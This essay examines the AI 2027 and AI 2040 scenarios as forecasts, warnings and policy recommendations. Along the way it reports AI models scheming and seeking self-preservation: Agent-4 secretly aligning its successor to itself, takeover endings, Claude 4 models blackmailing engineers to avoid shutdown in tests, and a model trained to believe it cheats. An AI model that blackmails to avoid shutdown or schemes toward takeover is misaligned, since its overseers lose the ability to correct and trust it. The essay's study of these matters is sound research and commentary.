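Writers on AI risk often say only that an AI's goals would differ from ours. For *AI 2027* the team had to choose particular goals. Lifland remembered sessions at a whiteboard where they tried to work out what the AI wanted at each point in the story, and why. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, the supplement on goals, sorted the hypotheses into six categories, and three of the authors gave the chance that each would feature prominently in the true account of Agent-3, the model before Agent-4:

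| What drives Agent-3's behaviour | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers' written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended, even where the rules differ | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting a high score in training | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies and generally useful goals | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |

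The columns add up to far more than 100% because an AI can have several goals at once.

A proxy is something that correlated with success in training but wasn't the intended goal. In Kokotajlo's example, researchers trained a small neural network to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was always somewhere in the top right area. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the network went past it towards the top right corner. Heading for the corner had worked as well as looking for cheese in training, so the researchers couldn't have told from the network's scores which of the two it had learned.

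In the story, Agent-3 ends up with a distorted version of its written rules. Agent-4, after heavier training, ends up with goals from the fifth row, such as gaining knowledge and influence. The 10% or 20% chance that Lifland recalled was for that specific outcome, while he gave the whole category 50%. The three authors' average for the category is 60%, higher than for any other except "something else", which averages 63%. But the plot needed a specific goal, and "something else" isn't one. The authors therefore chose one outcome that they found unlikely from a category that they found fairly likely.

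The work also showed that Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about what "aligned" means. Kokotajlo thought that an aligned AI would follow the written rules, while Lifland leaned towards the view that it would follow the developers' intentions. People can agree for years that they want aligned AI without noticing that they mean different things by it.

The team gave much less scrutiny to a larger assumption, that the AI would be misaligned at all. When Filan asked how they had decided how well alignment would go, Lifland said that misalignment was probably just the team's median view going in, and that "it's kind of hard to change your view". The supplement was the closest they came to thinking about the chance that alignment would go well. Writing the story made them specify what kind of misaligned AI they expected, but did little to test whether the AI would be misaligned. Writing a story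 is a poor way to find an assumption that every author already shares, because such an assumption leaves no gap in the plot.

### Whether writers or readers learn

The *AI 2027* team say they were "forced to be much more concrete than in usual discussions" and that they gained a better sense of the strategic landscape. Nobody measured what they knew before and after, but the examples above support their impression.

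Readers see only the finished story, in which the authors have filled every gap, and not the drafts that failed. Someone who reads the slowdown ending on its own could conclude that a pause of a few months is enough to solve alignment. The authors had found that they could not write a realistic ending without assuming this.

A finished story can also contain assumptions that its writers no longer hold. When Lifland and Kokotajlo began writing in early 2024, one company seemed to be ahead, so they gave the story a single leader, OpenBrain. As publication approached, the team could see that the race was getting closer, but they left OpenBrain in front because a big change would have affected the whole scenario.

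Readers can learn more from a story by arguing with it. The cryptographer Wei Dai asked why Agent-4 doesn't fight back when the researchers, having caught it, lock the memory that its copies share. Kokotajlo had thought of this objection but kept the scene because he could see a few ways it could make sense. For example, Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at corporate politics, or the committee might have made its decision out of Agent-4's sight. He added that Dai could treat the point as an objection to the slowdown ending.

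The *AI 2027* team wanted readers to write their own scenarios, branching off wherever they thought the original first went wrong. They asked for such work in the introduction to the PDF edition, "especially from people who disagree with us". They offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing their minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. They gave three existing works as examples of the quality they wanted, including Clymer's takeover story and *A History of the Future*.

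David Abecassis, who had commented on early drafts of *AI 2027*, wrote another branch of the story. *Rogue Replication Timeline* departs from *AI 2027* in mid-2026 to describe the more chaotic future its author expects. Within weeks of the original's release, Yitzi published *An Optimistic 2027 Timeline*, in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. On its blog, the *AI 2027* team replied that this could happen because, as with Lifland's monthly upheavals, each shock is unlikely but at least one will probably occur. If each has an independent 30% chance, though, the chance of all three is under 3%, so Yitzi's story is improbable as a forecast. It works well as an illustration because it draws attention to an unstated assumption in *AI 2027*, that nothing outside AI slows AI development for two years.

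Steven Veld, whom the team mentored through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, wrote the most methodical of these, a scenario with several AI companies in close competition. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* also explores what might happen if Agent-4 did not "go down without a fight", much as Dai had asked. It treats two changes as its main "independent variables" and keeps the original dates, as an experimenter would hold other conditions constant. But it also makes alignment slightly easier, the US government more competent and the AIs' powers of persuasion more important, so a reader can't be sure which change produced the different outcome.

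Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks, and Lifland put the attention at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Given that audience, he was disappointed overall. He thought few good pieces of work had built on the scenario, and the alternatives "weren't as exciting as we'd hoped". The team also complained that most of the bets sceptics offered came down to whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028, and asked for conditional bets about what would follow if one happened. Disputing a date takes much less work than writing a rival history, and a prize of $2,500 doesn't pay for the months that a good history takes.

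Lifland still thought that people who came to AI safety through *AI 2027* probably had a clearer picture of the danger than people who came by other routes. A clear picture is useful, but readers can have one without having found the assumptions in it.

### What writing scenarios does to judgement

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that the method has drawbacks. An author who has made most of a story concrete may become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. An author who has described one future in detail also finds it easier to imagine than other futures. People tend to judge events that they can easily imagine to be more likely, which psychologists call the simulation heuristic.

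Two researchers tested how scenario exercises change people's estimates, with differing results. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business strategy, reported experiments in 1993 in which people gave a range for an uncertain quantity before and after working with several scenarios. Their ranges tended to widen, which is usually an improvement because most people give ranges that are too narrow.

In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described a drawback of working through detailed scenarios. He had experts do this for the futures of countries, including Canada at a time when Quebec might have seceded. The probabilities they then gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. Experts with a more flexible style of thinking, who were generally the better forecasters, were more prone to this, apparently because they could see how almost any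 story might come true.

Both effects could come from the same process. Each scenario makes its outcome easier to picture, so people take more outcomes seriously, which widens their ranges, but they also give each one too much weight. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that AGI arrives before 2030, 30% that it arrives in the 2030s and 20% that it comes later or never. After writing a story for each, the forecaster raises these to 60%, 45% and 30%. These made-up figures add up to 135%, so they must be scaled down to total 100%. That gives about 44%, 33% and 22%, which is not far from the original view.

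If the forecaster writes only the first story, the figures become 60%, 30% and 20%, which scale down to 55%, 27% and 18%. The early date has gained probability and the other dates have lost it, and making the figures add up to 100% doesn't correct this. An author who gives only the probability of the early date won't see that the total is too high. Adding up the table of AI goals can't reveal the error either, since its categories overlap and have no correct total.

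An author who only wants to take neglected futures seriously can accept some inflation, but it is a source of error for one who also wants to predict. *AI 2027* had both aims. Its two endings share the same dates up to the autumn of 2027, so writing the second did nothing to balance the team's views about timing. The changes in those views are hard to interpret. Lifland's median for AGI moved seven years earlier during the writing. The simulation heuristic could explain this, but so could the rapid improvement in AI at the time, or Lifland's daily work with someone who expected AGI much sooner. Kokotajlo's median moved a year later over the same period.

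Authors can guard against anchoring on one future by recording their probabilities before they start to write, or by getting forecasts from people who haven't spent a year working on the story. The *AI 2027* team got independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue from FutureSearch, a forecasting company. AI Futures Project also recommends policies that would work in many plausible worlds, and says it writes scenarios with different starting conditions and branching points partly because of the danger of anchoring.

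## Warning: describing a future in order to prevent it

Vividness can distort a forecaster's judgement, but a warning depends on it, because readers must find the bad outcome real enough to act on. If their actions prevent that outcome, the story turns out to be false.

A warning can fail because nobody believes it, because readers believe it and give up, or because they respond in a way that brings the outcome closer. Success is hard to recognise. If no AI has seized power by 2035, people may have heeded the stories of takeover, or the danger may never have been as great as the authors thought. An observer can only check whether anyone acted because of a story and whether that made a difference.

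### What the authors hope for

In a footnote to the sentence about predictive accuracy on the front page of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and his co-authors write that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation because they want a self-fulfilling prophecy. They say they "emphatically are not doing this" and add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!" S.K., a commenter, quotes the footnote in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange with the blogger se gyges on the forum LessWrong.

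A forecaster can hope to be wrong without intending a warning, as a doctor does when giving a patient six months to live. But Lifland told AXRP that the team also chose the scenario form for its effect on readers. He said a scenario reaches a wide audience, is more likely to be read to the end, and feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. A warning needs all of these advantages, though they don't make a forecast more accurate.

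Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Part II tells the story of Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. They write in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that this story "isn't a prediction". They told it because stories "can be compelling in ways that dry reason cannot", and because they see value in imagining the future concretely. They also ask readers not to fixate on it, since any path told in such detail is improbable.

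Yudkowsky and Soares do predict the ending, because they think many paths lead to it. Suppose there are a thousand routes to extinction, each with a 0.08% chance of being the one that happens. Extinction then has an 80% chance, although a story about any single route is almost certainly wrong. But one story can't show where the other 999 routes lead. They offer alternatives at some points in the plot to suggest that these all end badly, but a reader who doubts this has to turn to the arguments in the rest of the book.

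In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they also wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible scenario" from among the plausible ones. Galvanic could instead have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the start of Chapter 7 to the events of Chapter 9. The choice makes sense for a warning, since events that readers can't follow won't alarm them much. But a slow takeover gives people more chances to notice and stop it, so readers may conclude that the danger is easier to catch than the authors believe.

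A forecaster would need a better reason to prefer the slower path. A warning only has to describe something likely enough to justify precautions, just as people insure their houses against fires they don't expect. The "might happen" in Clymer's title is therefore enough for a warning.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) quotes his definition, in which a false belief about a situation leads to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". In the standard example, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is about to fail, the depositors withdraw their money, and the bank fails. If the bank was already insolvent, the example doesn't fit the definition, because the belief was true from the start and the rumour only sped up the collapse.

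A successful warning is a self-defeating prediction, because it helps prevent the outcome it describes. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation about *AI 2027*, the interviewer mentions the theory that Hillary Clinton lost the 2016 election partly because forecasts showed her so far ahead that some supporters didn't vote. The interviewer adds that people came up with this explanation after the election, and that nobody is likely to admit they stayed home for that reason.

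A public forecast of human behaviour can be reliable even if announcing it changes what people do. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a figure that will still be right after they have reacted to it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed this, as did a paper on election forecasts by the economist Herbert Simon in the same year.

Let *p* be the published probability of a catastrophe and *f(p)* the true probability once people have responded to the publication. The forecast is accurate if *f(p) = p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of *f*. If *f* has no sudden jumps, it must have at least one fixed point, because *f(0)* can't be less than 0 and *f(1)* can't be more than 1, so *f(p)* must equal *p* somewhere from 0 to 1. This is the simplest case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used.

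An accurate forecast may not be the one that does the most good. For example, hearing of a higher risk could lead readers to take more precautions, but it could also make them rush because they fear that a rival will develop AI first.

| | Readers take precautions | Readers rush |
|---|---|---|
| True risk after the author publishes *p* | 0.5 − 0.3*p* | 0.2 + 0.5*p* |
| Accurate figure to publish | about 0.38 | 0.4 |
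| True risk if the author publishes 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| True risk if the author publishes 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

In the first case, solving *p* = 0.5 − 0.3*p* gives 0.5/1.3, or about 0.38. An author who cares only about prevention would do better to announce that catastrophe is certain, which would be a terrible forecast but would nearly halve the risk. In the second case, the same announcement would raise the risk from 40% to 70%, so that author should play the danger down.

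The accurate forecast is about 40% in both cases, so a forecaster with an excellent record could publish that figure without knowing whether a louder warning would help or hurt. Two people can also agree on the forecast and disagree about whether anyone should publicise it.

Exaggeration works in the first case only while readers trust the author. If they learn that the author always announces certain doom, they may react only a third as strongly. Publishing a forecast of 100% then lowers the risk from 50% to 40%, slightly worse than the 38% an honest author could have achieved with readers who still trusted the figures.

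Sometimes no published risk figure can be accurate. Suppose a government will stop an AI project if the published risk is 30% or more, and stopping it cuts the true risk from 50% to 10%. Any published figure below 30% is then too low, and any figure of 30% or above is too high. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found a related limit in a model of an economy under uncertainty, where a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. Jumps like the one in the example are realistic in AI policy, where governments either sign a treaty or don't. But if the forecaster is unsure what the government will decide, and the government's probability of acting rises gradually with the published risk, the jump disappears and an accurate figure exists.

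An author can avoid much of the conflict by publishing a conditional forecast. For example, the author could say that the risk is 50% if nobody does anything and 20% if people take every precaution. Both numbers stay correct whatever readers do, and the difference between them shows how much precautions would reduce the risk. The two endings of *AI 2027* serve a similar purpose, but without probabilities. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

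### Whether the story hides the ways out

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic who studies AI's effects on society, thinks that stories like *AI 2027* make bad outcomes harder to prevent. Soon after the release, she wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". In the conversation with Reboot, she expanded on her argument that the authors' credentials and the amount of detail make the events seem more or less inevitable, especially to people who haven't thought much about AI. She asked why the authors, if they want to prevent those events, don't point out where people could change course.

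Huang works on AI for a living, but she found nothing in the scenario that bore on her own decisions. Events in it move forward like a train. A friend of hers who works in AI safety found the story depressing and discouraging. Huang would rather people saw the future as something they build than as something that happens to them.

The scenario contains one conspicuous decision, the committee's vote on whether to slow down. Huang thought this made matters worse, because humanity's fate depends on whether the vote is six to four or four to six, and everyone else can only watch. The interviewer added that the story passes through other decision points without marking them, and that *AI 2027* could have described what a government or company might have done differently at each one. Climate scientists usually present their forecasts together with the actions that would change them. The interviewer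 thought *AI 2027* was like a climate scientist's novel about global warming that left those actions out.

According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. They planned to publish a positive vision and policy recommendations later, which he thought would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He also said that there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their connections. Huang found this reasonable but thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his influence. She also asked why the team hadn't waited to release the story and the recommendations together. The recommendations came the following year, in *AI 2040*.

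Kokotajlo's point about influence is the weaker part of his reply. To start a useful conversation, the story would have to reach and move readers, and those same readers might instead become fatalistic or decide to race. An author who expects a story to do much good and little harm needs to explain why its influence would differ. His point about order is stronger, since few people will consider a demanding plan to avoid a danger they haven't heard of. But a single publication could have followed the same order.

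Huang's worry about fatalism also changes the calculation about exaggeration. Suppose that people do most to prevent a catastrophe when the outcome seems open, and nothing when they think it is either impossible or certain. A made-up formula with this property is a true risk of 0.5 − 0.8*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the published risk. Announcing certain catastrophe then leaves the risk at 50%, the same as announcing no danger. Publishing a figure of 50% lowers the risk the most, to 30%. The accurate figure, which matches the risk that results from publishing it, is about 32% and so is nearly as effective. If readers do react this way, a story's matter-of-fact narration is a disadvantage, because it makes the outcome sound certain and so gives readers no reason to act.

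### Stories about a race

Huang told Reboot that hype can make a prediction come true when investors put large sums into a technology because everyone is talking about it, and the money helps it win the market. Fear between governments can have a similar effect. Suppose the American and Chinese governments would each pause AI development if they thought the other at least 60% likely to do the same, and each now puts the chance at 65%. A widely read story in which the other side keeps going might lower both estimates to 55%. Both would then race, and each would take the other's behaviour as proof that the story was right. This fits Merton's definition, because the belief that the rival would never pause was false until it spread.

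In the LessWrong exchange, se gyges contends that *AI 2027* has had this kind of effect. He writes that, whatever the authors intended, people mostly took it as a cautionary tale about competition with China. His main evidence is an interview that the US vice president, JD Vance, gave to the columnist Ross Douthat. Vance said he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Based on this answer, se gyges concludes that the story completely failed to make officials take a pause seriously.

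Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same answer. American policymakers have worried about competition with China for over a decade, and their usual response to any new technology is that America must win. The commenter therefore thought it a big accomplishment that a vice president hadn't immediately rejected a pause. In reply, se gyges wrote that if policymakers have to choose between pausing and beating China, the pause loses "100 times out of 100".

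The interview can't settle this, because it records only what Vance thought after reading the scenario. He could easily have been just as concerned about China before. If officials already believed, correctly, that there was a race, *AI 2027* didn't create a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense, though it might still have strengthened their belief.

S.K. argued that se gyges had misread the plot. China keeps going in both endings and gets a misaligned AI in both, and humans stay in control only in the ending where the Americans slow down. This account of the plot is right, but se gyges pointed out that only an American AI turns out to be aligned, so safety and American victory always go together, and that the arms race drives most of the story. America can also slow down without losing its lead only because OpenBrain is far enough ahead. An official could reasonably conclude that America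 should slow down when the danger signs appear, or that it should first build a longer lead so that it has time to slow down later. Acting on the second conclusion would speed up the race that the authors hope to prevent.

### Stories in the training data

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict enormous amounts of internet text, including stories about AI. During post-training, the developer teaches it to behave as an assistant. If most of the text about powerful AIs shows them lying and seizing control, a model that has learned it is an AI might behave in the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. In a note on how their fictional AIs are trained, Kokotajlo's team use this mechanism to explain why "tropes" from science fiction turn up in the behaviour of real AIs.

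Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, and varying what the training text contained about AI. They then gave the models thousands of dilemmas, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. An AI model wrote the dilemmas from texts about AI safety. In one based on *AI 2027*, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or, as Agent-4 tries to do, secretly loyal to the designer's own goals.

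For two of the models, the researchers added invented documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which AIs face similar dilemmas and behave either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

| Training text | Misaligned choices in dilemmas that the documents covered | Misaligned choices in other dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
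| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Removing the discussion of AI clearly helped, which supports the worry. But the filter replaced about 9% of the pretraining text, including neutral discussion of AI as well as text about evil robots, so the result doesn't show how much harm the frightening stories do by themselves. Adding documents about misaligned AIs had a much smaller effect, raising misaligned choices by six points in the dilemmas the documents covered and not at all in the others.

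After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with good examples. The model trained with bad examples fell between them, so it did better than the model that had never seen those documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm survived post-training. They trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is a simpler test than acting in the world.

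Before these experiments, the AI Futures Project had answered the worry in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean" of training text. The quantities in the experiment support this. The researchers added about five billion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) during the main stage of pretraining. A story of 50,000 tokens would have to appear 100,000 times to match that. But a famous story also leads people to write summaries, arguments and sequels, which add more text. For each dilemma that came from an article, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents showing bad behaviour and about as many showing good behaviour, and released them publicly.

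The group mainly argues that post-training shapes a model's values far more than pretraining does, and that this difference will grow as companies spend a larger share of their computing power on post-training. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude on fake documents saying that Claude cheats on difficult tasks. Claude then cheated more often, but simple post-training removed most of the effect.

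Later work partly supports this argument. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, Korbak and colleagues trained two versions of a larger model on Tice and colleagues' documents, one on the good examples and one on the bad, and then gave both reasoning training. On the original kind of dilemma, the version trained on good examples still did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions mostly behaved alike. When they acted as agents, neither differed significantly on average from a version that had seen no such documents. The researchers call these results preliminary and say they may have used too few documents.

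In some of Anthropic's own tests with fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, although the AI Futures Project had used Claude 4 as an example of a model that doesn't act like a science fiction villain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that this happened mainly because of gaps in safety training. Most of that training had used ordinary chats rather than tasks in which the model acts through software tools. When safety training hadn't covered a test situation, the model treated it as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. In a related test, it acted worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The Next Web (2026) quotes the researchers as blaming internet text that portrays AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation".

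Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and in their experiments such improvements lasted through further training. The result shows that stories can change a model's behaviour, but it is only indirect evidence that frightening stories caused the blackmail, since the researchers added good examples rather than removing bad ones. Post-training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas brought misaligned behaviour in these tests close to zero.

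The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. OpenAI used invented scenarios and left out safety training, while Anthropic also used documents that explained the reasons for good behaviour. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a single well-known story, but the results of both suggest that such a story has little influence on a model whose safety training covers its situation. The danger is greater in situations the developer didn't anticipate, which are the kind takeover stories usually describe.

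Even if writing about misalignment turned out to have a large effect on AIs trained on it, the AI Futures Project would rather have developers filter their training data, or add stories about AIs that cooperate with people, than have authors stop writing it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI, so developers may not need to filter out the warnings. The group also thinks that anyone who switches on a superintelligence while hoping its behaviour doesn't depend on odd details of its training text has already failed. It compares this to being locked in a self-driving car whose destination depends on the sum of all human writing, and begging people never to mention Death Valley.

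## Recommendation: describing a future in order to bring it about

Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note to *AI 2027* so that readers would not mistake its "slowdown" ending, in which humans keep control of AI, for a recommendation. They thought slowing down was better than racing, but they did not endorse many of the choices that people make in either branch. They promised recommendations that would be "quite different from what is depicted here".

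They published those recommendations in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. Larsen led the project, and his five co-authors include Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The old slowdown ending reappears there as a rejected option, Plan C. In the story, the US president has to choose a policy in 2029. Under Plan C, the leading American company uses part of its lead to work on safety, and the authors refer readers to the slowdown ending for what happens next. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario, quotes their verdict that Plan C is "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan". Plan D is a race at nearly full speed.

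### The deal

In Plan A, the president proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their AI chips, each country sends inspectors to the other's data centers, and all new training runs stop, though existing AIs keep serving customers. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power.

Research resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow AI development whenever they need more time to make it safe. Companies publish almost all of their research. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so that nobody has a monopoly. Growth in computing power has to be reversible, so China builds its new data centers in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, where the other country can seize or destroy them if the deal collapses. AI matches the best human experts in every field by 2035,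 and governments hold it at that level while researchers work on alignment. In 2040 they let it advance to superintelligence.

The fourth principle addresses a danger that the plan itself creates. Computing power keeps growing during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much of it and move faster than it would have without the slowdown. Destroying the newer data centers is meant to prevent this by returning both countries to roughly where they were before the deal.

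### Advice and prediction in one story

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that *AI 2040* "assumes the government does what we recommend". In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he said that everything in the scenario is a prediction except the key recommendations. By default, then, readers can take an event in it as something the authors think would follow if the government took their advice. This makes *AI 2040* a long conditional forecast, and the authors chose the condition because they want people to bring it about. On the scenario's website, AI Futures Project calls it a "forecast and recommendation", which is more exact than the announcement's "a recommendation, not a prediction".

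The authors also limited their requests to steps they could at least imagine a government taking, and from those they chose the best rather than the most likely. Kokotajlo said they didn't want to tell governments to "do everything we say forever", which would be arrogant and politically impossible. Their limit still allowed very ambitious requests. He thinks a major deal with China is unlikely, as is any rule that makes companies go much slower than they could. He thinks total research transparency is probably the least likely of all, but he argued for it against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would be enough.

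Kokotajlo's rule works well for events that nobody is giving advice about, such as how fast the economy grows. It works less well for the story's American government, which follows the authors' advice on some matters and its own inclinations on others. This government charges companies for permits to use computing power and robots, and pays most of the money out to citizens. According to Hamamoto, American adults each receive $45,000 in 2032, about 38 times the average of $1,200 abroad. In 2035 they receive about $1 million, about 111 times the average of $9,000 abroad. The authors recommend a dividend that includes some foreign aid, but they call the small payments abroad "a concession to political reality". Kokotajlo would like the payments to be equal in the long run. He gave this as one example of a grey area and said there were too many others to go through.

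A supplement called "Plan A Assumptions" separates the recommendations from the predictions, but anyone who reads only the story has to guess which of the government's decisions the authors would defend. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team had seen the problem before the launch but "could have been more clear", and that it might have done better to delay.

The group has used tabletop exercises to explore what would follow from the deal. About ten of its hundred or so exercises began with the US and China having informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these went much better on average than the rest. Some still ended badly. In one, the governments restricted computing power without making research transparent, so researchers made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, researchers did align the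 AIs, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. The exercises are only weak evidence for the plan, because there were so few of them and they began with an agreement already in place, so they can't show whether the two governments would ever reach one.

Readers disputed some of the political predictions. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argued that a frightened American government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to regulate them and negotiate with China. The commenter wrote that the government has the legal powers to do this, and that the country once banned alcohol outright. Plan B, in which the president controls a single merged project, comes close to this scenario, but it is not the recommended plan. If the commenter is right, this weakens the recommendation as well as the forecast, because the recommended plan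 depends on many competing companies staying in business.

### Recommending something unlikely

The authors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. 80,000 Hours gives their odds for it, or something like it, as 5% to 20%. Hamamoto, whose article was updated in October, reports a range of 3% to 15% across five of the six authors. The figures come from a supplement in which Lifland also estimated how each plan would turn out if the US attempted it from early 2029:

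| Plan | What the US does | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies through regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
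| D | Races | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than the others in the table. He still estimates a 28% chance of a takeover under Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15% and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

Kokotajlo has defended recommending what would be good even to people who probably won't listen. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this remark approvingly in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Lifland's numbers partly support this position. If the scenario makes Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.47 points, which is a large gain for a piece of writing.

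However, the best plan isn't always the best one to recommend. Moving one point from Plan D to Plan C+ raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.20 points. If campaigners could shift three points to domestic regulation with the effort it takes to shift one to Plan A, they would gain 0.60 points and should campaign for regulation. Authors choosing what to recommend therefore need to know how much their efforts would change each plan's chances, which the table doesn't show.

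This matters less if a half-adopted Plan A is still useful. Greenblatt says the plan is reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation, because verification and strong transparency would achieve a good deal by themselves. A prediction gets no such benefit from being partly followed. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn first thought the plan was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right, but later decided it was the best available plan for a very hard problem. Both judgements can be correct, although a plan that needs many unlikely things to go right is still worse than an otherwise equal plan that needs few.

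Kokotajlo has since moved towards the smaller request. He told Lawfare and 80,000 Hours that he wished the story had shown serious US regulation before the deal. He thinks China would take an offer more seriously from a government that had already made sacrifices at home.

Kokotajlo's forecast is another reason to start earlier. The story's default date of 2030 for superintelligence matches Larsen's median, but Kokotajlo expects faster progress. In July he gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, and the deal in the story comes only in 2029. So by his estimate, there is an even chance that the deal, which is the main recommendation, would come too late. The group published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August.

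### The "optimistic forecast"

The AI Futures Project paid Richard Ngo, a part-time consultant, to criticise the scenario while the team was writing it. At the group's request, he published his remaining objections at the launch as *Selective Optimism*, which nobody in the group had reviewed. Herman Kahn wanted people who recommend a policy to go back and ask how it might be wrong, and hiring a critic is a good way to do that. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* calls Ngo's criticism constructive but accuses Krier of seriously mischaracterising the proposal.

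Ngo calls *AI 2040* an optimistic forecast, something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. He grants that this form can show how the many details of a good future would fit together. But readers can't tell whether the authors want a particular event, are neutral about it, or dislike it and included it for realism. Omissions are just as hard to interpret, since the authors might have thought an event undesirable or impossible.

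Ngo's main example is the handover to AIs in 2040. This could be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or a good one they thought people would readily accept. Ngo would like a far slower transition. The story has a chapter called "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" in 2038 and reaches "Passing the Torch to AIs" two years later. He doubts that most people could understand and consent to such a change in that time, even if experts were confident.

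According to Zvi Mowshowitz, the authors would also prefer a slower handover, and Larsen directed critics to the supplement for the difference between aspiration and realism. This clarifies what the authors want, but it also supports Ngo's complaint, because Ngo had worked on the scenario and still found the text unclear. Mowshowitz thinks there is no good solution, since any story has to follow one path, and he would rather have an ambiguous story than none.

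Ngo also objects to the pace. Even after the slowdown, the scenario describes centuries of scientific progress in a few years. Real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. He argues that even people who want AI to speed up would find this destabilising, and that the authors have ended up advocating faster progress than almost anyone endorses. He fears that if well-known safety advocates present this as the achievable outcome, anything slower will look politically impossible. He gives no survey to support "almost anyone", but even if more people endorse that pace, authors who leave out a better future because it seems infeasible may help to make it infeasible.

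One of the authors' reasons for the pace is partly a prediction. They expect a deal to weaken over time, so they want to use the years it provides to solve alignment before it fails. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if he became convinced deals could last for decades, he would see a strong argument for something closer to Plan S, which halts frontier AI development for years. Someone who shares all his values could want a much slower plan only because they expect treaties to last longer.

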